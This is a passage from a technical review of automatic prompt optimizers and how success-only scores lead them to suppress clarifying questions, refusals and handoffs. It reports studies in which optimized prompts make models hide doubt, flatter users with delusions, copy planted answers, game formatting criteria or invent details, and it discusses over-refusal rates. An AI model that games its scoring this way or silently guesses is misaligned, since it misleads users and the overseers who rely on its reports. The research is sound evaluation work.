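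GPT-5's questions added an average of 2.6 points each, and the trained model's added 4.8. If a metric deducted 3 points per question, GPT-5's score would fall to about 20, below the 22.4 for not asking, while the trained model's would be about 28. A penalty meant to discourage needless questions could therefore produce a prompt that forbids all questions, if the optimizer can only compare poor questions with none.

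Some models ask questions even when nothing is missing. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, agents received the full description of a software bug and could still question a simulated user. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked at least one question in 96% of these tasks, compared with 100% when the description was vague. Qwen3-32B's rate fell much further, from 73% with vague descriptions to 17% with full ones. The prompt explained two tools for asking and gave examples of their use, which may have encouraged questions. Still, an optimizer that cut DeepSeek's questions on complete requests would be fixing a real fault.

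### An optimizer with instructions to teach asking

Ma and colleagues then optimized how agents ask clarifying questions. Each agent received a vague request, such as "I need to cancel a booking", and had to get the missing details from a simulated user. It could send a short text question or generate a web form. In each round, a language model read the scores from recent runs, along with the questions and replies from up to five of those runs, and revised the agent's prompt. The researchers instructed this model to teach the agent when to use text or a form, and to keep clarifications focused.

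Selection depended only on task success. A revision had to raise the average score on a batch of training runs, and it replaced the best prompt so far only if it also scored higher on separate validation runs. Asking questions did not directly affect the score.

| Benchmark | Measure | Before and after optimization |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (software repair) | similarity to the correct fix | 0.140 → 0.214 |
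| τ²-bench (airline service) | success, four model pairings | gains of 0 to 4 points |
| TravelGym (trip planning) | score out of 2.4, two pairings | 1.233 → 1.533 and 0.906 → 1.113 |
| WebArena (websites) | success, two pairings | 19.5% → 23.5% and 18.0% → 27.5% |

Scores rose in eight of the nine comparisons and stayed level in the other. Some of the improvement may be luck. Ma and colleagues ran the optimizer only where an agent with both tools had done worse than an agent with one of them, which favours cases where the starting score was low by chance. On three of the benchmarks, they also appear to have reported results on the same 200 runs' worth of tasks that supplied the training and validation data. The gains of a few points on τ²-bench could easily be noise, but the larger gains on TravelGym and WebArena are less likely to be.

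The optimized prompts mostly restrict questions, though none of the printed ones forbids them altogether. One WebArena prompt told the agent that "productivity is the primary objective" and that it should explore the page first and ask only when a single missing fact blocked its progress. The TravelGym prompts favoured short, single questions, and one had the agent search the database before asking. These rules may well be improvements, since a customer gains nothing from telling an agent what it could have looked up.

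That fits the earlier comparison of asking and guessing when a user can reply. But the experiment can't isolate the metric's effect, because the rewriting model was explicitly told to teach asking. If it had been told only to improve success, the same metric might have produced stricter rules. A useful comparison would change only the rewriting model's instructions and keep the simulated user and scoring the same.

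Two of the τ²-bench prompts also introduced handoffs. One told the agent to stop after two unsuccessful questions in a row and transfer the customer to a person with a one-sentence summary. The other had the agent offer a transfer as one of three options. The simulated users partly explain these handoffs, because asking them more questions often didn't help. A quarter of them played amateurs who answered "I don't know" to anything technical, and others refused questions that came in the wrong form. A transfer may also have avoided lowering the score on tasks where the database should not change.

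GEPA's point nine and this two-question rule come from closely related benchmarks, but the first instructs an uncertain agent to keep trying supported actions, while the second instructs it to hand off to a person once the customer can't help. Optimizers scored only on success evidently don't all learn the same rule about handoffs.

### Missing counts

None of these studies reports how often an agent asked a question or transferred a customer before and after an optimizer tuned its prompt on success alone. Ma and colleagues come closest, with a score they call "proactivity". It is higher when an agent finishes tasks with fewer rounds of questions and less sensitive information from the user, so despite its name, it can rise when the agent asks fewer questions. The score rose in six of the nine comparisons, fell in two and stayed level in one.

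Zhou and colleagues measured turns, tool calls and the amount of text the agent read. They found that optimized prompts usually made agents take more turns, largely to check their work. A longer run can therefore contain fewer clarifying questions, so the length of a conversation is not a reliable measure of how many the agent asks.

Instructions that never mention questions can change how often an agent asks them, so reading the prompt isn't enough either. *LHAW* compared four ways of organizing GPT-5.2's work on the simulated company's tasks. The version that made an explicit plan before acting asked the most questions, perhaps because planning exposed gaps in the request. An optimizer that removed a planning step to save time might reduce questions without writing any rule about them.

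Handoffs would be easy to count. In τ²-bench a handoff is a tool call, and Zhou and colleagues' method already records every tool call in the benchmarks they tested. Some optimizers cap the rate of handoffs, so they have to count them too. Clarifying questions are harder to identify when the agent asks them in ordinary text, but not when it has to use a tool to ask, as in *LHAW* and Ma and colleagues' experiments.

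The counts would need to separate cases where the agent should defer from cases where it shouldn't. The shop would count questions on ambiguous tickets separately from questions on clear ones, and transfers of fraud cases separately from transfers of forgotten passwords. If an optimized prompt halved the total number of questions, the agent might only have stopped asking for order numbers that customers had already given, or it might have stopped asking questions on the ten tickets where it had been right to ask.

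## Can the suppression be read in the optimized prompt and removed?

The suppression can be partly read and removed. Optimizers often write a rule against deferring in plain English, and a developer who finds it can delete it. In the closest experiment, on a task where admitting doubt lowered the score, deleting such lines cut the unwanted behaviour by about half, but the experiment didn't involve refusals, clarifying questions or handoffs. An optimizer can also suppress deferral without writing a rule, through an output format or a choice of examples.

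### Rules in GEPA's published prompts

Agrawal and colleagues print the best prompt they found for each benchmark and model next to its seed prompt. The seed prompts are a sentence or two long, so the optimizer added nearly everything in the optimized prompts.

Questions in the HotpotQA benchmark require facts from more than one article. The system searches for passages, summarizes them, searches again, writes a second summary and answers. The seed prompt for the second summary only names the fields to read and the field to produce. For Qwen3 8B, GEPA expanded it into a page of instructions, including one to "infer connections or generalize based on contextual clues" if critical details are missing. The prompt's example of connecting facts clearly is "Stan Kroenke owns Sports Direct and Arsenal F.C." Kroenke does own Arsenal, but Sports Direct is Mike Ashley's company, and the prompt's next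 line names Ashley as its founder. The model received this false statement with every question.

For the first summary, GEPA wrote nearly the opposite rule. If information is absent, the model should "explicitly state that it is missing" and suggest search terms. The rules probably differ because the system searches again after the first summary, so naming a gap there can lead to the missing fact. After the second summary, the system only has to write the answer, so naming a gap doesn't raise the score, just as asking a clarifying question doesn't when nobody can answer it.

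GEPA doesn't always write such a rule. With GPT-4.1 Mini on the same benchmark, it left the seed prompt for the second summary unchanged, and its prompt for the final answer allows the model to "state uncertainty when appropriate".

Refusals are harder to judge from the text. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed formatting instructions, the seed prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini's final check doesn't mention refusing, while GEPA's version mentions it several times. For harmful requests, GEPA's version calls for "disclaimers or refusals if instructed", and it also requires the model to respect ethical guidelines. But it bans apologies and explanations that the user hasn't asked for, and it puts the user's exact specifications above the model's usual norms. The added mentions of refusal don't necessarily make the model more cautious. Under the seed, any refusals came from the model's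 own training, and the new text may make some of them depend on the user asking for one.

Comparing a prompt with its seed therefore proves that the optimizer added a rule, but not that the rule changed the model's behavior or that the optimizer kept it because it raised the score. The second summary's rule about inferring may have come from the written feedback, since the prompt refers to an "ideal summary" that the feedback describes.

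### A format with no room for a question

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The seed prompt was to solve the problem and put the final answer in a box. Under GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model must reason internally and then output only the box, and any explanatory text or surrounding sentence "will be considered incorrect". Accuracy on 250 fresh problems rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. Giummarra and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to answers being in the expected format.

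A model that follows this prompt can't ask what an unclear problem means or point out that it has no solution, unless it puts the message inside the box. On MATH-500 this does no harm, because the problems have answers and nobody is there to reply. The prompt contains no line about questions, so a developer who searched it for "ask" or "clarify" would find nothing to delete. GEPA's prompt for a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, permits brief working before the box, where the model could mention a doubt.

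Their HotpotQA prompt for DeepSeek is more explicit. The model must give its best guess "even if the question is truncated, ambiguous, or you are unsure", because a reasonable guess "massively outperforms silence". This instruction repeats the argument that guessing earns a better completion score than not answering. Each reply was limited to 512 tokens (short pieces of text), including the model's hidden reasoning, so some replies probably ran out of space and came back empty. The optimizer may have written the rule to prevent these empty replies, but it also covers ambiguous questions.

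The DeepSeek prompt did no better than the seed. On 500 fresh questions, it scored 80.9 for word overlap with the correct answer and the seed scored 81.5, a difference well within chance. For Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA tried other prompts on the same task and returned the seed. A developer with the DeepSeek prompt could go back to the seed and so remove the rule without having to identify it. The choice is harder on MATH-500, where the restrictive format came with a real improvement.

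### Exploits written in plain English

If deferring costs points, a reader would like to know how reliably the optimized prompt reveals that the model has learned to avoid it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested a more general version of this. They studied reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in how it works instead of doing the task well. They built three tasks with flawed scores and ran GEPA on each, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the task model:

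- In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the score rewards the hinted answer.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about delusional beliefs. Notes from earlier chats show whether each user trusts AI or doubts it, and the score rewards agreeing with the trusting ones.
- In Word Chain, the model links two words through common phrases and then lists reasons why each link might be invalid. The grader reads this self-criticism, so admitting a flaw can cost points.

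Word Chain is the task closest to deferral, because the model loses points for expressing doubts the user asked to hear. GEPA's highest-scoring prompt for it ends with the instruction to "never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer".

Biddulph and Carroll also trained the same model on each task with reinforcement learning. For responses that exploited the score, they had a language-model judge look for a statement of the exploit in the optimized prompt for GEPA and in the written reasoning for the trained models.

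Among models that exploited the score most of the time in Word Chain, the judge found the exploit in trained models' reasoning for 1% of responses and in GEPA's prompts for 93%. The 93% comes from runs in which the researchers told the rewriting model to look for exploits. With ordinary instructions, the figure was 32%. This figure is more relevant to a developer tuning a support agent, who would use ordinary instructions, but it comes from a single search. The other ordinary searches on this task didn't produce prompts that led the model to exploit the score most of the time.

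The judge's rules may explain part of the low figure. A strict format that merely left out the self-criticism didn't count as a statement of the exploit, so the judge would have missed a prompt like the boxed-answer one. A second judge, Claude Opus 5, found a statement in 14 of 63 sampled Word Chain prompts in which the first judge had found none.

The other tasks gave clearer results. In Hinted MMLU, 95% of GEPA's prompts mentioned the exploit, and the extra instruction to look for exploits made little difference. In Targeted Sycophancy, the trained models with the highest rates of exploitation stated the exploit in their reasoning about 45% of the time, less often than comparable GEPA prompts did. The second judge would have put that figure nearer 75%, which is still below GEPA's.

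Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning step by step, which gives prompts an advantage over written reasoning. They don't expect prompts to have the same advantage on complicated exploits, such as those in coding. Guessing an order number instead of asking for it is simple enough to belong with the exploits they tested.

### Deleting the lines

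The same researchers then tried prompt sanitization, which means removing the lines that cause the unwanted behaviour and keeping the rest. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the optimized prompt and a description of the exploit, as a stand-in for a person who knows what to look for. In a second version, they told it only to remove anything that exploits a flaw in the evaluation. These are the Word Chain results:

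| Prompt | Responses without genuine self-criticism | Intended score |
|---|---|---|
| As GEPA wrote it | 47.0% | 0.392 |
| Sanitized, with the exploit described | 24.7% | 0.492 |
| Sanitized, with only the general definition | 43.4% | 0.412 |

The intended score averages the quality of the word chain and whether the response contains genuine self-criticism. Chain quality, calculated from the table, fell only from about 0.25 to 0.23, so deleting the lines did little harm to the model's ordinary skill, and the whole improvement in the score came from the return of self-criticism.

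The general definition failed because Gemini 3 Pro had no information that every user asks for a critique, so it didn't recognize instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" as exploits. "Do not ask clarifying questions" would be just as easy to miss because it reads like ordinary advice about efficiency. Whoever cleans the shop's prompt needs to know that the agent is supposed to ask when a customer has two open orders. The general definition worked about as well as the specific one in the other two tasks, where the exploits were copying a planted answer and flattering people with delusions.

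Deleting a line also doesn't restore what the optimizer removed. In one Word Chain example, GEPA had written a reply format with three parts, the chain, the phrases and a "critique" that only confirmed each link. The sanitized version drops the third part, which leaves no place for criticism. In the shop's prompt, deleting "never ask which order" would still leave an instruction to return an order number and no sentence about asking. Gemini 3 Pro was instructed not to add anything new, but the shop can restore the seed prompt's sentence about asking.

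The sanitized prompts scored lower on the flawed metric, as they should. But a developer who compares the two versions on that metric will think the sanitized one is worse, and another round of optimization could restore the deleted line.

### Habits and leftovers

Some suppression never appears in the prompt because the model already behaves that way. In an earlier version of Word Chain, the request for self-criticism was less forceful, and the model rarely criticized its answers whatever the prompt contained, so GEPA had nothing to gain from adding a rule against it. Likewise, if an agent seldom asks customers questions, the optimizer could finish its search without adding a rule about them. The telecom agent that made up account details instead of asking for them is a similar case, since GEPA's prompts never mentioned the problem.

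Other lines have an effect that their wording doesn't reveal. Biddulph and Carroll found that after Gemini 3 Pro removed the main description of an exploit, leftover phrases sometimes preserved part of the exploit. In Hinted MMLU, a sentence describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy the planted answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, advice to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" led the model to support users' delusions with pseudoscience.

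Two reasonable instructions can also conflict. In the earlier Word Chain, some prompts required the model never to use a weak link and always to produce a chain of exactly three words. When it couldn't do both, the model usually used a weak link without mentioning the weakness. A support prompt with the rules "never guess" and "resolve every request in one reply" could similarly lead a model to guess what an ambiguous ticket means without saying that it guessed.

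Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice most of these leftovers because they look odd. That seems right for a grading script or quantum jargon, but less convincing for a support agent's prompt, where a line about resolving requests in one reply looks normal.

A reader can also make the opposite mistake and blame a rule that the model ignores. In Hinted MMLU, the judge flagged 30 of the 56 prompts under which the model rarely followed the hints. Most of the 30 told the model to repeat an answer it had supposedly given earlier, but the user's message asked it not to rely on that answer, and the model often obeyed the user. In a test of one such prompt, removing the user's sentence raised the average score from 0.69 to 0.87. Deleting such a rule may change little until someone edits another part of the conversation.

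Shortening the prompt can help reviewers find the lines that matter. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model divide each prompt into pieces and remove different combinations, keeping the versions with the best balance of length and score. In every task they could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the score, and the exploit was still explicit in the shorter versions. This makes review easier, but it is risky if the score gives no credit for deferring. If a sentence about when to ask the customer survived optimization, it would add length without raising the score, so the procedure would tend to remove it.

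### Prompts that game the criteria

Long prompts make any such review harder, and optimizers differ greatly in how much they write. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) introduces an optimizer in which one language model compares the outputs of two prompts and another rewrites the losing prompt. The paper compares it with TextGrad on 148 requests with strict formatting rules, each of which GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. In this test, the optimizer rewrites the request itself, so it can change the task.

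Optimized prompts often changed the original request. TextGrad changed a request for at least 50 sentences to exactly 65, and other rewrites banned words that the original allowed. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking, meaning that the prompt games the evaluation criteria instead of satisfying them properly. GPT-4.1 judged each prompt for this three times, and the majority verdict was used.

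| Prompts | Flagged for prompt hacking | Passed all 20 runs | Length compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | – | 1 |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% | 14.7 times |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% | 4.7 times |
| PrefPO, told to change little | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 times |

The flagged changes concern sentence counts and vocabulary, so the table doesn't show how often an optimizer suppresses refusals or questions. The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, before any optimization, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgments. The gap between TextGrad and PrefPO is too large for a few false alarms to explain, but the exact percentages could easily be wrong.

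PrefPO passed almost as often as TextGrad, so most of TextGrad's additional changes did little to raise its pass rate. An instruction to change as little as possible would probably also preserve more of a seed's rules about asking. But PrefPO scored nearly seven points lower with that instruction here, and the instruction wouldn't protect a rule that lowers the score, because the optimizer could still remove that rule with one small edit.

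### Suppression through examples

If the optimizer writes a rule against refusals or clarifying questions, a reviewer can quote the rule and question it. Suppression is harder to spot when it comes from the optimizer's choice of examples, because every example may be correct and the problem is that it left out examples of the model refusing or asking for clarification.

Suppose BootstrapFewShot adds four examples from the shop's 40 tickets, and each shows a request followed by an order number. Ten of the 40 tickets call for a question. If the optimizer had chosen four tickets at random, it would still have missed all ten about 30% of the time:

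$$\binom{30}{4}\Big/\binom{40}{4} \approx 0.30$$

A reader who sees no question among four examples can't tell whether the metric filtered questions out. With 16 examples, the chance of seeing none without filtering falls to about 0.2%, which makes their absence good evidence of filtering if the reader knows how many tickets called for a question. The optimized prompt doesn't include that number, so the developer would have to save the discarded runs and count how many ended in a question.

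Examples can also contradict the instructions above them. Agrawal and colleagues also print MIPROv2's prompts, each with its first worked example. For HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, the instruction asks for a summary "grounded in the evidence provided". The example asks in which city the architectural style of a church in Bologna originated. The passages describe a Renaissance facade but don't mention where the style began, and the model answers Florence from general knowledge. Someone who checked only the instruction would think the model had to stick to its sources, when the example shows it adding a fact they don't contain.

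The IFBench prompt for Qwen3 8B has a similar conflict. It instructs the model to "avoid any unverified claims". In the example, a user asks for Harry Potter's social media handles in exactly eight bullet points. The model's reasoning notes that a fictional character has no accounts of his own, but the reply lists eight related accounts without telling the user this. The reply meets the formatting rules, which are what the benchmark tests.

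In another HotpotQA example, the model does admit a gap. It notes in a summary that the passages don't name a football club's league, then writes a search query to find it. That admission could stay in the example because a later step was able to act on it.

Removing this kind of suppression requires changing the set of examples. Deleting an example that ends in an order number also removes whatever the model learned from it about reading tickets, and the remaining examples still never show the agent asking a question. Adding one example in which the agent asks, and one in which it rightly doesn't, addresses the gap more directly. The developer has to measure whether that works for a given model.

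### A before-and-after test

A person reading the prompt can miss suppression or blame the wrong line, so the shop should also test the prompt on cases the optimizer never used. It could write these in pairs, with the two cases differing in one detail, such as "cancel my order" from a customer with two open orders and from a customer with only one. The agent should defer in the first case of each pair and act in the second.

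The test should record what the agent does (ask, refuse, abstain, hand over or attempt the task) instead of a single score. It also needs a simulated customer and an output format that accepts questions. Running several versions of the prompt on the same cases helps to locate the cause:

| Comparison | What a difference in correct deferrals means |
|---|---|
| Seed and optimized prompt | Optimization changed how the agent defers |
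| Optimized prompt with and without the suspect line | That line causes at least part of the change |
| Prompt without the line, before and after restoring the seed's sentence | Deletion alone wasn't enough |

If the agent also rarely defers with the seed prompt, the habit was there before the optimization. If deleting the suspect line in the optimized prompt has no effect, the format, the examples or another instruction may be responsible.

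Because every version faces the same cases, the shop can compare two prompts using only the cases where the result changed. Suppose 60 cases call for deferring, and the agent handles 52 correctly with the seed but 40 with the optimized prompt, because it loses 14 and gains 2. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. A split of 5 to 2 would be unremarkable, since one at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time. Giummarra and colleagues use a more general form of this test, in which they randomly flip the sign of each difference thousands of times and count how often the total is at least as large as the real one.

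Reusing the same 60 cases to improve the prompt would invite the lucky gains that optimizers get from a small dev set. For the best of *k* edits tried on *n* cases, Giummarra and colleagues put the expected gain from luck alone at roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the differences between two versions on a single case. If an edit changes the result on about one case in six, with gains and losses equally likely, *σ* is about 0.4. Trying ten edits on 60 cases would then produce an apparent improvement of around 11 points even if none of them worked. Giummarra and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide, since successive edits resemble one another, but their own results include a striking reversal. On HotpotQA with Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised its score by 15.6 points on the questions it used for selection, then did 3.2 points worse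 than the seed on fresh ones. The shop can avoid this by setting aside a second group of paired cases and running them once, after it has settled on the final wording.

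## Do objectives that count refusals and handoffs prevent it?

Objectives that count refusals and handoffs can stop an optimizer from suppressing them, but only if they penalize leaving out necessary ones as well as making needless ones. In one study, limits on both harmful replies and needless refusals produced a chatbot prompt that still refused harmful requests and cut needless refusals by more than half. The same study's customer-service tests limited transfers to a human but didn't penalize failing to make necessary ones, so an agent could meet the limit by never transferring anyone.

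### Three ways to combine several scores

A developer who measures deferrals separately still needs a rule for comparing prompts that do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose 20 of the shop's 100 tickets need a person, and the agent could in principle solve the other 80. The agent misses a handoff if it keeps one of the 20, and makes a needless handoff if it hands over one of the 80.

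| Prompt | Solved (of 80) | Missed handoffs (of 20) | Needless handoffs (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Hand over clear cases | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Hand over if in doubt | 70% | 10% | 10% |

The first prompt has the highest completion score. A weighted sum that subtracts both kinds of error from the share solved gives the three prompts scores of −15, 55 and 50, so the clear-cases prompt ranks first. The in-doubt prompt wins only if a missed handoff counts more than 1.5 times as much as the other kind of error. The shop can't calculate that threshold until it has seen the prompts.

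A Pareto front keeps every prompt that no other prompt beats on all measures. GEPA uses a front across tasks, but this example uses one across measures. All three prompts stay on the front, so the shop still has to choose one. The prompt that never hands over stays because it solves the most tickets.

Explicit thresholds do. If the shop allows at most 10% of each kind of error, only the in-doubt prompt qualifies.

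A prompt can be on the Pareto front and still break every limit, because its place there depends only on how it compares with other prompts. Suppose the search has found two prompts that solve equally many tickets. One misses 20% of the needed handoffs and has a 15% rate of needless ones, and the other has those rates reversed. Neither is better on both measures, so both are on the front even though each breaks both limits. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) therefore treats finding the front and finding the best prompt within known limits as separate problems.

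*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a Pareto front with limits, keeping the front during the search and applying the limits only when choosing which prompt to deploy. This avoids discarding a useful compromise early, but it doesn't help if the search never found a prompt within the limits.

### How CAPO adjusts its weights

Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, build the limits into the search itself. CAPO stands for Constraint-Aware Prompt Optimization. It is a different method from the Cost-Aware Prompt Optimization of *CAPO* (2025), which has a successor in *MO-CAPO* (2026). The newer CAPO looks for the prompt *p* that solves

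$$\max_p R(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_i(p)\leq\tau_i\ \text{for every } i$$

Here *R* is the average task score, *C*ᵢ is the average of a quantity the developer wants to limit, such as transfers to a human, and *τ*ᵢ is that limit. Each of these quantities can have its own test cases, so a developer can measure refusals on harmful requests and task success on ordinary ones.

During the search, CAPO ranks prompts by a weighted score in which each cost has a weight *λ*ᵢ, called a multiplier:

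$$J(p)=R(p)-\sum_i\lambda_i\big(C_i(p)-\tau_i\big)$$

In each round, a language model reads examples of failures and broken limits, along with the current weights, and rewrites some of the best prompts. CAPO scores the new versions and updates each multiplier:

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\text{clip}\big(\lambda_i+\beta(\hat C_i-\tau_i),\ 0,\ 10\big)$$

*Ĉ*ᵢ is the measured cost of the round's best prompt, and *β* sets the step size. In the customer-service experiments, every multiplier started at 1 and *β* was 4. Each multiplier rises when its cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, but stays between 0 and 10.

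With both limits at 10% and both multipliers at 1, the shop's clear-cases prompt scores 0.80 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.75. The in-doubt prompt sits exactly on both limits, so it scores 0.70 whatever the multipliers are. The clear-cases prompt leads, and its errors set the update:

- missed handoffs: 1 + 4 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 1.4
- needless handoffs: 1 + 4 × (0.05 − 0.10) = 0.8

The clear-cases prompt now scores 0.80 − 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.70, tying with the in-doubt prompt. If it remains the top prompt for one more round, the multipliers become 1.8 and 0.6, its score drops to 0.65, and the in-doubt prompt scores higher, so the search finds the right weight without anyone having to guess it.

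A fixed weighted sum can't enforce limits, even when its formula includes them. If the multipliers never change, the limits add the same constant to every prompt's score and so don't affect the ranking.

### What "six out of six" covers

Dong and colleagues tested CAPO on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench with two task models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1. They set limits on transfers to a human, extra tool calls and prompt length. The comparison included GEPA; APO, an older optimizer that also rewrites prompts from written criticism; and MOPO, which selects by Pareto front. All of them received the same measurements.

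| Method | How it combined the scores | Combinations in which it met every limit |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | none | 1 of 6 |
| APO | fixed, equal weights | 1 of 6 |
| GEPA | fixed, equal weights | 1 of 6 |
| MOPO | Pareto front | 0 of 6 |
| CAPO(EA), a variant that selects parents differently | adjusted weights | 3 of 6 |
| CAPO | adjusted weights | 6 of 6 |

This is good evidence that adjusting the weights helps an optimizer stay within limits, but it is weaker evidence about handoffs. Of the 16 runs in which APO, GEPA or MOPO failed, only three exceeded the limit on transfers. The other 13 failed solely because of tool calls or prompt length. For example, MOPO's telecom prompt for GPT-5-mini failed because it was 5,016 characters long and the limit was 5,000.

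CAPO met some limits just as narrowly. Its airline prompt for GPT-5-mini used 104.9% more tool calls than the reference solutions, just under the 105% limit, and the standard error was about nine points. The test sets were also small, with 20 airline tasks and 40 each for retail and telecom. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that meeting every limit on a test set doesn't guarantee meeting them in general.

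The result also depends on the step size, *β*. Of the four values tested on the airline tasks with GPT-5-mini, only *β* = 4 produced a prompt within the limits. Just showing the rewriting model the limits didn't work. On telecom tasks, this led to 75 transfers per 100 conversations, above the limit of 65.

Staying within the limits can reduce the number of tasks solved. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.1, the seed prompt solved 55% but broke two of the three limits, while CAPO's prompt met all three and solved 45%, or two fewer tasks. In the other five combinations, CAPO's prompt solved at least as many tasks as the seed prompt.

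### A limit on transfers in one direction

CAPO's transfer cost is the average number of transfer-tool calls an agent makes per conversation. A lower value always counts as better, even when the customer needed a person.

| Transfers per 100 conversations | Limit | Seed | GEPA | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5-mini | 35 | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| Airline, GPT-5.1 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 55 |
| Retail, GPT-5-mini | 15 | 12.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
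| Retail, GPT-5.1 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Telecom, GPT-5-mini | 65 | 80 | 80 | 62.5 |
| Telecom, GPT-5.1 | 65 | 65 | 212.5 | 45 |

In the first row, the seed prompt was already at the limit, yet transfers fell from seven to one in 20 conversations. This can happen because, under the formula, fewer transfers raise the score whenever the multiplier is above zero, even when the prompt is within the limit. At the starting weight of 1, cutting transfers from 35% to 5% of conversations adds 0.30 to the score, as much as solving another 30% of the tasks. The update would then take the multiplier to 1 + 4 × (0.05 − 0.35), which is below zero, so CAPO would set it to 0. CAPO would then stop penalizing transfers, but nothing in the cost would lead it to restore transfers that customers needed.

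The share of tasks solved rose from 25% to 45%, so many of the lost transfers were probably needless. But task success can't show that all of them were, because the benchmark checks the database, which a needed transfer leaves unchanged.

Dong and colleagues set the limits relative to how the seed prompt behaved on training tasks, not to how many customers needed a person. The airline limit is therefore 35 for GPT-5-mini and 80 for GPT-5.1, although both models served the same customers under the same policy. GPT-5.1 gets the looser limit because it transferred more often under the seed prompt, even though a more capable model might reasonably need less help.

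If handoffs are capped below the true need, the agent will miss some. When a share *π* of conversations need a person and the cap *τ* is lower, the agent must miss at least 1 − *τ*/*π* of them. For example, if 20% of conversations need a person and the cap is 15%, the agent must miss at least a quarter of those that need one.

An agent that never transfers anyone satisfies any upper limit on transfers. One version of the method, DCAPO, trains the model that rewrites the prompts instead of using a fixed one. In four airline runs with smaller task models, agents using its prompts made no transfers, although the limit allowed 30 per 100 conversations. These agents met every limit in the experiment but solved only 20% to 30% of their tasks, and most businesses would worry about an agent that fails that often and never hands a customer to a colleague.

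CAPO's instructions for the airline agent also restrict transfers, allowing a request for a human only "if no combination of tools and policy-compliant actions can complete the task". The seed prompt didn't mention transfers. APO and MOPO produced similar rules, which isn't surprising, since their scores also penalized transfers. No run in the study scored task success alone, so we can't tell whether penalizing transfers made the rules stricter.

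The same CAPO prompt does, however, encourage clarifying questions. It instructs the agent to ask for clarification instead of making assumptions when a tool call fails. The objective penalized tool calls but not questions, so the agent could avoid a penalty by asking the customer instead of looking something up. An objective can therefore discourage one kind of deferral while accidentally protecting another.

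The shop can fix this by replacing the single transfer cost with the two errors in its table, missed handoffs and needless ones, each measured on its own cases and given its own limit. Suppose the shop caps all transfers at 20 per 100 tickets. A prompt that hands over all 20 tickets that need a person and four others breaks the cap, while one that hands over 15 forgotten passwords and no fraud cases passes. With a 10% limit on each kind of error, the first prompt passes because it misses no handoffs and makes only 5% needless ones, and the second fails because it misses all 20. CAPO's formula can accommodate this unchanged, and the added work is labelling which tickets need a person.

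### Limits in both directions

Dong and colleagues optimized a chatbot's prompt for grade-school maths while limiting both kinds of refusal error. The chatbot could fulfil at most 5% of harmful requests and refuse at most 12% of harmless ones that sounded alarming, such as how to kill a Linux process. Each refusal test had 128 requests. Two further limits covered long replies and mistakes in counting letters.

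| Prompt | Maths solved | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 93.0% | 0.8% | 17.2% |
| APO | 88.3% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| GEPA | 92.2% | 0.8% | 15.6% |
| MOPO | 89.1% | 1.6% | 13.3% |
| CAPO(EA) | 92.2% | 3.1% | 10.2% |
| CAPO | 89.8% | 0% | 7.8% |

CAPO's prompt cut needless refusals from 22 to 10, and the model still fulfilled no harmful requests. This is the clearest case of an optimizer removing only the refusals a developer doesn't want. The baselines also kept harmful replies rare, because their scores counted such replies as well. APO missed the over-refusal limit by one request. For a developer who mainly wants to preserve good refusals, measuring them seems to matter more than how the scores are combined.

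A limit can also let an optimizer produce a prompt that fulfills more harmful requests than the seed did. The seed fulfilled one of 128 harmful requests and the CAPO(EA) prompt fulfilled four, while a 5% limit allows six. The difference between the two prompts could be chance, but a team satisfied with its current refusals should set the limit near the seed's rate.

The text of CAPO's chatbot prompt is less reassuring than its score. It tells the model to give "usable, concrete guidance instead of generic refusals" and to answer requests framed as fiction or education with specific examples that nobody could use to cause harm. If few of the test's 128 harmful requests used such a framing, the score would be weak evidence of how the model applies that rule.

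### Lowering both error rates at once

It is easy to reduce either over-refusal or harmful replies by letting the other increase. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) looked for changes to a safety instruction that would lower both. Their task model was Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. Adding a one-sentence safety instruction reduced the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 26.53% to 13.81%, but raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 11.59% to 19.59%.

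Their method looks inside the model. It compares the model's internal activations with and without the safety instruction and calculates a number *s*, which is 1 when the instruction has no effect and grows as the effect gets stronger. The search then minimizes

$$-\,\text{average}_{\text{harmful}}\big(s^2\big)+\rho\cdot\text{average}_{\text{harmless}}\big((1-s^2)^2\big)$$

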